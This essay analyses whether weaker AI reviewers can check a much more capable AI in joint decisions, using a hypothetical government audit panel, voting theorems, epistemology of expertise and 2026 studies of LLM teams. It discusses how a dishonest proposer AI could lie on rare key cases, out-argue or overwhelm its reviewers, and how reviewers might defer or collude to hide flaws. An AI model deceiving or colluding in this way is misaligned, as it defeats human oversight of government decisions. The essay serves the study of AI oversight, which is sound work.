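# Deference by weaker AI reviewers to the most capable system in joint decisions

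## Unequal AI reviewers and the claim that checks need rough equals

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have AI systems review one another's decisions, so that no system acts on its judgment alone. The idea comes from human institutions, where courts review ministries, auditors review accounts, and a committee can outvote its most capable member. The people in these institutions usually don't differ much in skill, but AI systems can differ far more, because an organisation may run the strongest available model beside older or cheaper ones. If one system is much more capable than the rest, the others may defer to it, lose every argument with it, or fail to keep up with its output. In each case, their approval would be weak evidence that a decision was sound.

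In a hypothetical case, five AI systems do much of the administrative work of a national government. Their principal, the party whose instructions they carry out, is the head of government's office. Citing data protection, the office tells them to send it every audit report first, and to pass the report to the legislature only once the office has cleared it. Before they act, the five must decide together whether the instruction would weaken collective human control, meaning people's ability to see what those in power are doing and to reverse it through legislatures, courts, elections and the press. System A is far better at this kind of legal and political analysis than B, C, D and E, which are about equally good at it. A writes a forty-page analysis concluding that the instruction is harmless, and the other four must approve or reject that conclusion.

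A may well be right, since governments hold back personal data for ordinary reasons. But a clearance step with no deadline would also let one office withhold any audit it disliked indefinitely. The reason to have five systems is that B, C, D or E might notice this if A missed it or left it out.

### Why people propose panels of AI systems

One motive for using a panel is the loss of human officials who could resist orders. The research organisation Forethought warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that as AI replaces humans in government, no one will remain who could refuse an unlawful or anti-democratic order, or delay carrying it out. If a human civil service received the audit instruction, at least a few people could query it, stall or resign. A panel with a duty to examine instructions would restore some of that resistance. Forethought's *AI-Enabled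 Coups* also raises the possibility that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Other writers assume that no individual system will deserve trust. In AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler describes an arrangement in which AI models compete to write plans and to criticise them, people choose among the plans with advice from further competing systems, and other systems monitor the execution. He traces the idea to about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. The hope is that any one critic can foil a deception, making the whole arrangement more trustworthy than its parts. Whether highly capable systems would collude instead is a separate dispute.

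Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply this idea to constitutional design. They argue that "power must check power" and want governments to run AI systems with distinct values, such as equity or due process, to check the systems of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a judicial AI might test an executive agency's risk assessments against constitutional standards. *AgentCity* (2026) gives a more detailed design for economies of AI agents, with legislating, executing and adjudicating branches that each constrain the other two. The design deliberately gives the branches different information. Legislators see performance data but not the internal state of the executing agents, while adjudicators see the audit trail and the votes but cannot command either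 of the other branches.

A small working panel already exists. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that sends a question to several language models, has them review and rank each other's answers, and leaves the final response to a "Chairman" model, according to his description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*. VentureBeat reports that the reviewing models see the answers without the names of the models that wrote them. The default council used leading models from four companies, so its members were probably close in capability, but a single model still decides the final response, however good the reviews are.

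These proposals differ on how closely the reviewers must match the system they review, and some explicitly call for comparable capability. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin recommends that any dangerously clever AI face rivals that are just as smart. He says they must be independent, "relatively equal" and motivated to hold each other to account. Evans and his co-authors imply something similar when they mock the idea of a securities regulator hiring business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI-driven trading platforms.

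Holden Karnofsky takes the other side in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He would deliberately include systems whose limitations make them both safer and less capable, because a powerful system would then have to deceive a variety of reviewers, each weak in a different way. That is a real argument against insisting on equally capable reviewers, and Forethought's advice about suppliers strengthens it. Five copies of one model would be exact equals, but they would share every blind spot. A government that wants independence may therefore have to accept some inequality, since models from five suppliers would have fewer blind spots in common but would hardly ever be equally capable.

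The fullest case that checks need rough equals comes from political theory. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of legitimate government all assume that those who govern and those who hold them to account have roughly similar minds. His best example is the central bank. Legislators understand less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but with staff economists they can tell whether inflation is on target, weigh the bank's testimony and replace its leadership. These checks can fail one at a time. A bank may be secretive about its reasoning, for example, and still have to answer to a committee. Rost argues that if an agent is far more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance for themselves.

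Rost writes about people overseeing a single superintelligent system, and he grants that several such systems checking one another would change parts of the analysis. The point about joint failure still applies to the audit case. If B cannot tell whether A's forty pages are sound, three more signatures from C, D and E, who cannot tell either, add very little scrutiny.

### Ways for a panel to reach the same verdict

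In the audit case, A is the *proposer*, the system whose plan or answer is under review. B, C, D and E are *reviewers*, panel members whose approval the decision requires. The *capability gap* between two systems is the difference in their measured skill on the same kind of task. If A finds the hidden problem in 95 of 100 test instructions and B finds it in 40, the gap in reviewing instructions is wide, but B might still match A at bookkeeping.

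*Rough equals* are systems close enough in capability that each can find the other's errors, as B and C probably can. That makes the claim that checks need rough equals nearly true by definition. The claim becomes informative only if someone measures the capability gap separately, for instance by test scores, and then asks how wide it can grow before the weaker system stops finding the stronger one's errors.

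B shows *deference* if it approves A's assessment because A wrote it and has been right before, without checking the reasons. *Persuasion* is a change of verdict through arguments, sound or not. For example, B might object that the clearance step has no deadline, then withdraw the objection when A replies, rightly or wrongly, that an older statute already sets one. *Conformity* is a change of verdict to match the others, and it requires neither an argument nor an expert. C conforms if it has doubts but changes its vote because it sees that B, D and E have all approved. Conformity can even work against A, if the four weaker systems agree on a different verdict first.

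A deferring reviewer has no view of its own, but its approval is easy to confuse with honest agreement, in which B might trace what happens to an audit report under the new rule, find that a deadline does apply, and reach A's conclusion independently. Deference also differs from *collusion*, in which B finds the flaw and approves anyway because approval serves an aim that A and B share and would hide from the people they work for.

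All of these can leave the same record, five votes for "harmless", so telling them apart takes experiments. Testers could remove A's name from the assessment. B should still agree if its agreement was honest, but not if it was deferring to A, unless it recognises A's style. Testers could also plant an error that B has shown it can find. B will then object if it checks the assessment, but sign if it defers. A colluding reviewer might sign in both tests, or might notice the test and behave well. Hiding the names, as Karpathy's council does, therefore guards against deference, but not against collusion or a text that persuades whoever reads it.

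Two procedures put arguments in front of a *judge*, the person or model that decides after hearing them. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers. A could argue that the audit instruction is harmless while a second copy of A argues that it is dangerous, and B would decide between them. MIT Technology Review described an early version from researchers at OpenAI, in which a second AI system disputes an action with the first in plain language while a person watches. It was meant for actions whose logic is too complex for a person to follow. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers who first proposed debate had reservations from the start, noting that people tend to believe what they want to hear and that some people probably judge debates better than others.

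In *consultancy*, a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. For example, A might be told to defend "harmless" whatever the facts, and B could ask questions before deciding. The audit panel as first described looks more like consultancy than debate because only A has written a case, although A picked its own side.

### When an approval is a formality

A reviewer's approval is a *formality* if the reviewer approves harmful proposals almost as often as good ones. Detecting this requires measuring both approval rates.

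Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful, so 1,000 proposals include 50 harmful ones and 950 good ones. One reviewer approves 98% of the good proposals and 90% of the harmful ones, or 931 good and 45 harmful. Of its 976 approvals, 4.6% are harmful, so its approval barely lowers the chance of harm from the original 5%. Another reviewer approves 90% of the good proposals and 30% of the harmful ones, or 855 good and 15 harmful. Of its 870 approvals, 1.7% are harmful.

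The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (approval rate for harmful ÷ approval rate for good)

The odds before review are 5 to 95. The fraction in brackets is 0.92 for the first reviewer and 0.33 for the second. If the fraction were exactly 1, an approval would carry no information.

The better reviewer rejects 95 good proposals in 1,000, against 19 for the lax one, so an office in a hurry might well prefer the lax one. People learn almost nothing from the lax reviewer's approvals, but its rejections are worth reading. It rejects 24 proposals in 1,000, and 5 of those, about one in five, are harmful.

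An overall approval rate close to 100% does not by itself show that a review is a formality. The table compares the two reviewers with three others, and 5% of proposals are harmful in every case.

| Approves of good proposals | Approves of harmful proposals | Approves of all proposals | Harmful share of what it approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 97.6% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 52% | 97.6% | 2.7% |
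| 100% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 30% | 87.0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 5.0% |

The first two reviewers have the same overall approval rate, but one stops about half of the harmful proposals and the other stops a tenth. A flawless reviewer approves 95% because most proposals are good. The reviewer in the bottom row looks severe because it rejects half of all proposals, but it decides at random. A table like this also can't capture deterrence. A proposer that expects serious review may never submit its worst plans, in which case a high approval rate is a sign that the review works. A high approval rate at a real court could likewise mean either that its review is lax or that it works.

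The most important measure is therefore the approval rate for harmful proposals. It can't be known in live use, because nobody knows for certain which approved proposals were harmful. Testers would have to give the panel instructions they already know to be harmful, along with the best case A can make for each. Without A's case, they would learn only how B reviews bare instructions, which is a different and probably easier task.

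The same arithmetic shows how much a panel can lose through deference. Suppose four reviewers each approve 90% of good proposals and 30% of harmful ones, judge independently, and must all approve. A harmful proposal then passes 0.8% of the time, and only about 1 in 1,500 approved proposals is harmful, though a third of the good ones also fail. If three of the four copy the first, the harmful share of approved proposals goes back up to 1.7%. If all four copy A, everything A proposes passes, and the share goes back to 5%.

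### The argument for parity, in premises

The case for rough equals runs as follows:

1. A check works only if the reviewer's verdict varies with the quality of the proposal.
2. A much weaker reviewer cannot judge that quality unaided.
3. Its verdict therefore rests on the proposer's arguments or on the proposer's standing.
4. A much more capable proposer can make bad proposals look good, or can produce more than anyone can inspect.

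Therefore, when the capability gap is wide, approval becomes a formality.

The first premise almost restates the measure above. One can still doubt it, because a review whose verdicts are worthless may help by slowing a decision and leaving a record for people to read.

Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which a reviewer has no access to, from incomprehensible reasoning, which the reviewer could not follow even with full access. If A's reasoning is only opaque to B, someone can give B A's working notes. The second premise requires that A's reasoning be incomprehensible to B, so that the notes do not help. Rost expects this when one party reasons in ways the other cannot, but it is less clear that it happens between two language models that differ mainly in size and training. B could try to judge A by its track record instead, but then someone has to decide which outcomes count as good,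 and A may be better at that too. An obvious objection to the premise is that finding a flaw in a plan may take far less skill than writing the plan.

The third premise is that if B cannot assess the instruction itself, it has only A's forty pages and A's reputation to go on. That list may be incomplete, since B might also have test results, outside records or a rival's rebuttal, or might refuse to approve what it cannot check.

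The fourth premise covers two ways B can fail to check A. The first is that A's arguments are too good for B to judge. Karnofsky compares this to an eight-year-old who must decide which of two arguing adults is lying, and he calls the outcome "genuinely uncertain". The second is that A produces more material than B can read, whether or not the arguments are good. For example, A might send B three hundred assessments in a morning, of which B reads nine. Both are open to the objections that a false claim may be harder to defend than a true one, however able the advocate, and that a panel can limit how much it considers.

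The four premises can hold even if A is honest. A might sincerely misjudge the clearance step and defend its mistake as skillfully as it does everything else, and B would have just as much trouble finding the error.

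## When following the most capable member is correct

If A is honest and right more often than the others, the other four may do best to approve whatever it proposes. Suppose A judges 95% of instructions correctly, B, C, D and E each judge 65% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote of the five is right about 86% of the time, so the panel gets more answers right if A decides alone.

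### Weighting votes by accuracy

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem in 1785. In its original form, the theorem assumes that voters are equally accurate and err independently. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, ask how a group should decide when its members differ in accuracy. They take two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following either of the better members alone. But if each of the better members has three times the weight of each weaker one, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two better members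 then decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

The best weight for any member depends on p, its probability of being right:

weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

The group adds up the weights on each side and takes the heavier side. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem. A vote from a member with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p ÷ (1 − p). If the votes are independent, these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The economists Nitzan and Paroush found the same rule independently in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman acknowledge that pattern-recognition researchers had already worked out the mathematics.

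With natural logarithms, A's weight is 2.94 and each reviewer's is 0.62. The four reviewers' weights total 2.48, so A should prevail even if all four disagree with it. All four would oppose A in about 2% of cases, and A would be right in 61% of those. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) calls letting the best member decide the "expert rule". A fifth reviewer at 65% would bring the others' total to 3.10, enough to outvote A if all five agreed, but the panel's accuracy would rise only from 95% to just under 95.1%.

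A member's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but whether its vote can change the outcome also depends on the other members' accuracy. Shapley and Grofman give an example with three members who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best rule is to always follow the 70% member. If the 55% member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority. B's vote on the panel can therefore carry information but never change the outcome.

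### An expert that may be dishonest

All this assumes that A's errors are honest. If A instead deliberately gives the wrong answer with probability q and otherwise tries its best, its reliability is 0.95 × (1 − q). Four reviewers who agree multiply the odds for their answer by (0.65 ÷ 0.35)⁴, or about 11.9, so A must be right at least 92.2% of the time to outweigh them. Once q exceeds about 3%, A's reliability drops below that level, and the panel is more accurate if unanimous dissent overrides A. If q exceeds about 18%, three objections out of four should be enough to override it.

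The next table shows what the panel loses under each rule. It assumes that the reviewers are still right 65% of the time when A lies, which is optimistic if A can argue its case to them.

| Who prevails | Correct verdicts if A is honest | Deliberate wrong answers the panel stops |
|---|---|---|
| A, always | 95.0% | 0% |
| A, unless all four reviewers disagree | 94.5% | 18% |
| The majority of all five | 85.8% | 56% |

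The rule that is most accurate when the expert, A, is honest provides no protection against A's lies. A unanimous veto lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it stops fewer than one in five of those lies. A majority vote stops more than half of them, but it makes the panel wrong nearly three times as often when A is honest.

A threshold of 3% is also hard to use. Telling an A that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time takes several hundred test instructions with known answers, and a dishonest system might behave well in tests. It also needn't lie at a steady rate. If A gives honest advice on 999 instructions and lies on the one that would let the government hide its audits, q is 0.1%. Letting A decide everything, including that instruction, would still give better average accuracy.

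This is partly because the theorem assumes that all errors are equally bad and that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. Neither assumption holds for the audit panel. Suppose, as before, that 5% of instructions are harmful, and that each system is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones. If an honest A calls an instruction harmless and all four reviewers call it harmful, the odds are still about 30 to 1 that it is harmless. But if hiding audits from the legislature is more than 30 times as bad as delaying a harmless instruction, the panel should still block the instruction. Shapley and Grofman allow for such caution by requiring a special majority for changes that a group is reluctant to make, such as constitutional amendments. So a government could have good reason to give the weaker reviewers a veto even if it doesn't suspect A of anything.

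Independence matters even more. If B, C, D and E come from the same developer and always make the same mistakes, their four votes should count as one, with a weight of 0.62. A would then have to lie in about 32% of cases, rather than 3%, before their unanimous dissent should override it. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters with correlated errors into blocs and giving each bloc a single weight based on its overall accuracy.

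They also describe a group in which unanimous agreement is a bad sign. One of the three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right in 81% of cases. A rule that follows a two-to-one majority but rejects a unanimous verdict is right in 82%, because all three voters agree only when the two reliable ones are both wrong. In a note, they imagine that an opponent has deceived or bribed one voter. The case is extreme, but a panel with one compromised member could resemble it.

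Applying the theorem also requires knowing each member's accuracy, which is hard to measure. Shapley and Grofman report that, under certain assumptions, how often a voter agrees with the majority is a good guide to its proper weight. This method would fail badly on a panel that defers. If B, C, D and E copy A, A always agrees with the majority and looks infallible. Experiments are also needed to determine whether language models in a discussion give a named expert close to its proper weight.

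Lastly, the theorem covers only choices between two options. The panel might prefer a third, such as accepting the instruction with a two-week deadline for clearance. Shapley and Grofman point out that a group can break a longer list into a series of two-way choices, but the order of those choices may affect how often it gets the right answer.

### Pairs judging faint signals

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment on human vision that comes close to putting a number on how equal two members must be. Pairs of people saw two displays, each a ring of six striped patches shown for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose which display they thought it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then learned which answer was correct. The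 researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew, and did the same for the pair's joint answers.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivity did better than their better members, although earlier research had mostly found that groups rarely outperform their best member. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both people's displays on some trials. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise. When only one had it, pairs did not reliably gain, and most pairs in which the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity did worse than the stronger member alone.

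Two further experiments separated the effects of discussion and feedback. The gain disappeared when members could see each other's choices but not discuss them, even though they were still told the right answers. Members who could talk still gained without ever being told the right answers. So discussion gave them useful information that they could not get from seeing the choices alone.

Bahrami and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the two people share only their confidence on each trial. A person's confidence is the contrast difference they perceived, divided by the noise in their own perception. The pair adds the two confidences and chooses the display that comes out ahead. If the members have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, the signal in this sum is proportional to s₁ + s₂. The two noises are independent and each has size 1, so together they have size √2. The pair's sensitivity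 is therefore

joint sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

If the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1, the pair outperforms it only if the weaker member's sensitivity is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If the weaker member's sensitivity is 0.5, the pair's is 1.06, which is 6% higher than the stronger member's alone. If the weaker member's is 0.3, the pair's is 0.92, which is 8% lower.

The loss comes from adding the confidences with equal weight. A person with poor eyesight may feel as sure as a person with good eyesight, and the model does not correct for this. The researchers also considered a model in which people share both what they saw and how noisy their perception was. Joint sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. The pair at 1 and 0.3 would reach 1.04, a small gain. The researchers rejected this model because pairs with unequal noise did worse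 than it predicts, although they could not rule out that people shared both kinds of information and used them badly. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later experiments by Koriat in which pairs followed confidence even when it misled them, and did worse together than alone.

The threshold supports, with measured skill rather than by definition, the claim that joint decisions need rough equals. It would also count against the audit panel. On a visual task where one person is right 95% of the time, a partner at the threshold would be right about 75% of the time. B, at 65%, would fall below the threshold, with only 23% of A's sensitivity, and the two together would score about 92%, worse than A alone.

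But the 41% threshold depends on this way of combining judgments and disappears when votes are properly weighted. Adding a weak but honest and independent reviewer can't lower the accuracy of a panel that weights votes correctly, though its vote may never change the result. The participants could also consult only their memory of a flash, whereas B can point to the sentence where a deadline ought to be. Both members of each pair wanted the right answer, so the experiment measured whether a weaker partner improves a joint decision, not whether it can catch a stronger partner that is lying. Bahrami and colleagues leave the question of how widely the limit applies to future research.

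### Whether to replace one's judgment or weigh the expert's

Philosophers have similarly debated what a person should believe when an expert disagrees with them. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that an authority's judgment should replace one's own, and Linda Zagzebski extended this from political authority to belief. On their view, B still has its reasons for doubting A but should no longer count them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know they are in a hurry, but does not weigh that against the light.

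Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Raz's main argument and then attacks it. Suppose B is wrong more often than A. If B makes up its own mind first and then gives A's opinion some extra weight, it makes errors as rarely as A when it comes round to A's view, but at its old, higher rate when it keeps its own. So B does best if it lets A's view replace its own every time. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject must predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green only 75% of the time and are right about 62% of the time.

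Lackey replies that B could get the same results by weighing both opinions, if it gave A's enough weight to win every time. The voting arithmetic supports this, since with weights of 2.94 for A and 0.62 for B, B can count its own opinion in full and still side with A. Lackey also thinks people can do better than the rats, for instance by following an expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful.

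Lackey's main objection is that if an authority's judgment fully replaces a person's own reasons, the person has no way to reject an absurd claim. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that the patient may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can do this only by weighing the advice against everything else they know, which full replacement rules out.

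Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower form of replacement. An expert has normally considered whatever evidence a layperson has, so a layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice. On this account, replacement does not hold if there is reason to think that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations outside their field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. Laypeople also keep any reasons from outside the expert's field, such as the number of other experts who disagree.

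If A says "harmless" and B's independent analysis says "harmful", B should be 91% confident that A is right. If B's analysis uses only evidence that A has already weighed properly, B should be 95% confident, as if it had no opinion of its own. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* argues against Lackey that giving even a little weight to one's own evidence changes one's confidence. The arithmetic is right, but the change is a mistake only if the expert has taken that evidence into account.

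Suppose, then, that B notices that the audit instruction sets no deadline for clearance, and A's forty pages never mention this. Lackey would say B should weigh the omission, and Grundmann would say B may do so, because B has a reason to think A overlooked something. The two views differ if A does mention the missing deadline but dismisses it with a legal argument that B cannot follow. Grundmann would normally have B accept A's conclusion, however wrong it seems, because things often seem wrong to people who lack training. For example, most people would guess that adding 12 metres to a rope around the equator would barely lift it off the ground, but it would stand 1.9 metres clear all the way round. Lackey would have B keep weighing its doubt, which protects B from a bad argument but also lets B treat its own ignorance as evidence.

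Dishonesty is harder for the replacement view to handle. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey argues that the newer versions do not escape the problem either. One of her cases, which Hexsel discusses, is a doctor who used his medical expertise as cover for abusing patients. If such a doctor tells a patient that what he is doing is standard practice, replacement seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel answers that the view tells people to adopt what an expert believes, and a lying expert does not believe what he says. A patient who has reason to doubt his sincerity is free to use her own evidence. That answer saves the theory but doesn't help B much, because B sees only what A writes, and the panel exists partly to find out whether A believes it.

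Replacement has another problem on a panel, even if it is right about belief. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski accepts that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority says, so one would have had the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had said it. If B votes on this basis, it will sign whichever verdict A wrote, "harmless" or "harmful", and its approval is a formality. Lackey similarly argues that jurors would be largely superfluous if they had to accept what an expert witness told them.

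However, B might reasonably believe that A is probably right and still report that its own analysis found a missing deadline. The weighted vote depends on such reports because the theorem combines independent judgments. If B adjusts its verdict towards A's before voting, the panel counts A's opinion twice. Lackey also warns that people who rely wholly on an authority stop gathering evidence, and have little left to rely on if they later reject that authority. If the government discovered after two years that A was unreliable, reviewers who had merely copied A would have no earlier objections to revisit.

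### Choosing between experts

All of this assumes that B knows who the expert is. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. This is difficult because a person who could decide by checking the experts' reasoning would hardly need them.

Suppose the government adds a sixth system, F, which is as accurate as A, and F calls the audit instruction dangerous. Lackey objects that replacement gives B no guidance in this case, since B cannot adopt two contradictory verdicts and has set aside the evidence it could use to choose between them. Under the weighted vote, A and F cancel out, so the four weaker reviewers decide. If they judge independently and break ties at random, they get about 72% of these cases right, and the six systems together are right about 97% of the time, compared with 95% for A alone. So weaker reviewers that should never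 outvote a single honest expert become useful when there are two experts who sometimes disagree.

B still can't easily judge which of them is right. Lackey suggests that people can assess experts as advisors by how clearly they explain, how well they answer questions and how open-minded they are. That may work for a hospital ethicist, but it is a risky test for A, which could explain a false conclusion as clearly and patiently as a true one.

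Results are a better guide when understanding them takes no expertise. In Grundmann's example, an astronomer is far better than a layperson at predicting a comet's return, but no better at seeing whether it has appeared. B could similarly ask A and F to predict how many audit reports will reach the legislature within a month, and then count them. But the count would come after the reports had been held back, and a dishonest A could make accurate predictions for years before it lied about something that mattered.

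## Whether weaker models follow a stronger one in discussion

The voting theorem would give A nearly five times the weight of any other member, but nobody sets the weights in a discussion. A's influence on B depends on how the conversation goes as B reads A's assessment, responds to it, and hears from C and D. The others could defer to A so much that their approval is a formality, or so little that the panel wastes its best member.

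Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether weaker models follow a stronger one. In one, weaker models dilute an expert's answer with their own, even when the expert is identified. In the other, they adopt most of a stronger model's correct answers, but if that model lies, they do worse than they would without it.

### Teams that bargain with their expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put language models in teams of four. Each model first answered alone. The four then shared their answers and talked for four rounds in random speaking order. Finally, each model gave a final answer and the majority decided.

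Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In one, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 pieces of equipment by their importance for survival. The error score adds up how far each item is from its place in NASA's ranking, so an item the team puts third and NASA puts first adds two points. Another task uses the same format for a yacht fire and scores the team against a ranking from the US Coast Guard. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student president.

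The members were all copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, two small and inexpensive models. The researchers made one copy the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. The expert had more information than its teammates but was no more capable.

| Task | Error of expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
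| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, though it helped with the student election. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion did little damage. Teams did worse than the expert alone when three of the four members lacked the expert's information.

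The instructions explicitly told every member to adopt the expert's whole ranking as a baseline, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging, but the members averaged anyway. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits already controlled temperature. A teammate called these points valid but still proposed eighth place as a compromise.

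To see how common this was, Pappu and colleagues had another model label the conversations, and two people checked a sample. On the moon and election tasks, teams did worse the more often non-experts proposed a middle position (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the team's shortfall) and better the more often they deferred to the expert. Teams also did worse when the expert made concessions. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant. These correlations don't establish that compromise caused the errors, since a confusing conversation might produce both.

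Compromise is a third possibility besides deference and independent judgment. A member that splits the difference in effect gives everyone similar weight, which is the same mistake that pairs of people make in Bahrami's model when they add their confidences equally. The problem gets worse with more members. When the researchers compared teams of two, four and eight, the larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks.

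Compromise might also protect a team from bad advice. In a separate test, the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, and the teams did only slightly worse. But this test had just three runs per condition, and unlike a dishonest A, the saboteur was neither more capable than its teammates nor presented to them as an expert.

### What the 41% shortfall measures

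The same study also tested teams on five standard benchmarks, with 100 problems from each. These teams combined different models, so their members actually differed in skill. The headline result is that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, but these figures don't measure the gap between a team and its best model.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the team scored 28.0%. An ideal that picks a correct member whenever at least one member is correct would score 47.5%. The difference is 19.5 points, or 41% of the ideal score. No real panel could reach the ideal without already knowing a good deal about the answers.

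| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | Ideal choice of member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
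| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

According to the paper's conclusion, teams fell short by this much even when they knew which model was the expert, but the calculation uses results from the teams that did not know. For the teams that knew, the same formula gives a shortfall of 3.7% to 24.2%. Those teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and scored half a point below it on the fifth.

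The teams had help that a government could not give its panel. The researchers named the best member separately for each problem, and on SimpleQA they also told the teams in the prompt that the expert's answer was known to be correct. With 100 problems, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance. Still, the teams used the information when they had it, which is hard to reconcile with a general unwillingness to follow experts.

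Some weaker models followed a stronger one without being told which was the expert. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and its three teammates between 12.5% and 15%. A plain vote among the four models scored 14%, and discussion raised this to 28%, presumably because the teammates adopted GPT-5's answers on many problems. This hardly happened on MATH-500, where the best member scored 73.5% and the next best 59.5%. Discussion there improved on a plain vote by only two points until the researchers named an expert.

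So the clear failures are on the ranking tasks, and even there a strong enough instruction helped. An automated search for better prompts reduced the moon team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone in that test. The best prompt included the advice that copying the expert's ranking exactly was "the safest strategy". If someone gave the audit panel such a prompt with A as the expert, the panel might become more accurate on average, but the other four members would have been told to sign A's conclusion.

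### Panels that absorb a stronger model's answers

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, studied panels made up of two copies of one model (the receivers) and one different model (the peer). All three answered alone, then revised four times, each time after reading the others' full responses. For comparison, the researchers ran panels of three copies of the receiver. They defined gain as the improvement beyond what those copies achieved by talking to one another.

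Their formula for the gain after the first exchange is

gain ≈ κ × capability advantage × reception

The capability advantage is the peer's accuracy minus the receivers' accuracy on the same problems, or zero if the peer is weaker. *Reception* is the share of cases in which a receiver that began wrong becomes correct after a correct peer speaks. Fitting the formula to nine combinations of models and tasks gives a constant κ of about 1.09.

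One receiver, the small open model Qwen-7B, solved 58.7% of a set of hard mathematics problems on its own. Gemma-3-12B solved 67.8%, an advantage of 9.1 points. When Qwen-7B began wrong and Gemma began right, Qwen-7B switched to the right answer 62% of the time. The predicted gain was about 6.2 points (1.09 × 9.1 × 0.62), and the actual gain was 7.9.

The researchers then replaced Gemma with the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 80.2%. The advantage rose to 21.5 points, while reception stayed at about 60%. The formula predicts a gain of about 14 points, and the actual gain was 16.9. The formula's predictions are somewhat low in both cases, but they correctly show the stronger peer helping about twice as much.

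Across the nine original combinations, the formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gain, but Nilayam and colleagues warn that the fit is partly guaranteed by arithmetic. Suppose Qwen-7B solves 59 problems out of 100, and Gemma solves the same 59 and 9 more. Those 9 are Gemma's whole advantage and also the only problems on which Qwen-7B can learn from it. If Qwen-7B accepts Gemma's answers on 62% of them, it must gain 5.6 points. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but the closer they come to doing so, the weaker the evidence a good fit provides.

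A better test used the reception measured with one peer to predict the gain from the other, without refitting. The predicted gains were 6.6 and 15.1 points, and the actual gains were 7.9 and 16.9. This is decent evidence for the formula, though it comes from one receiver and 262 mathematics problems.

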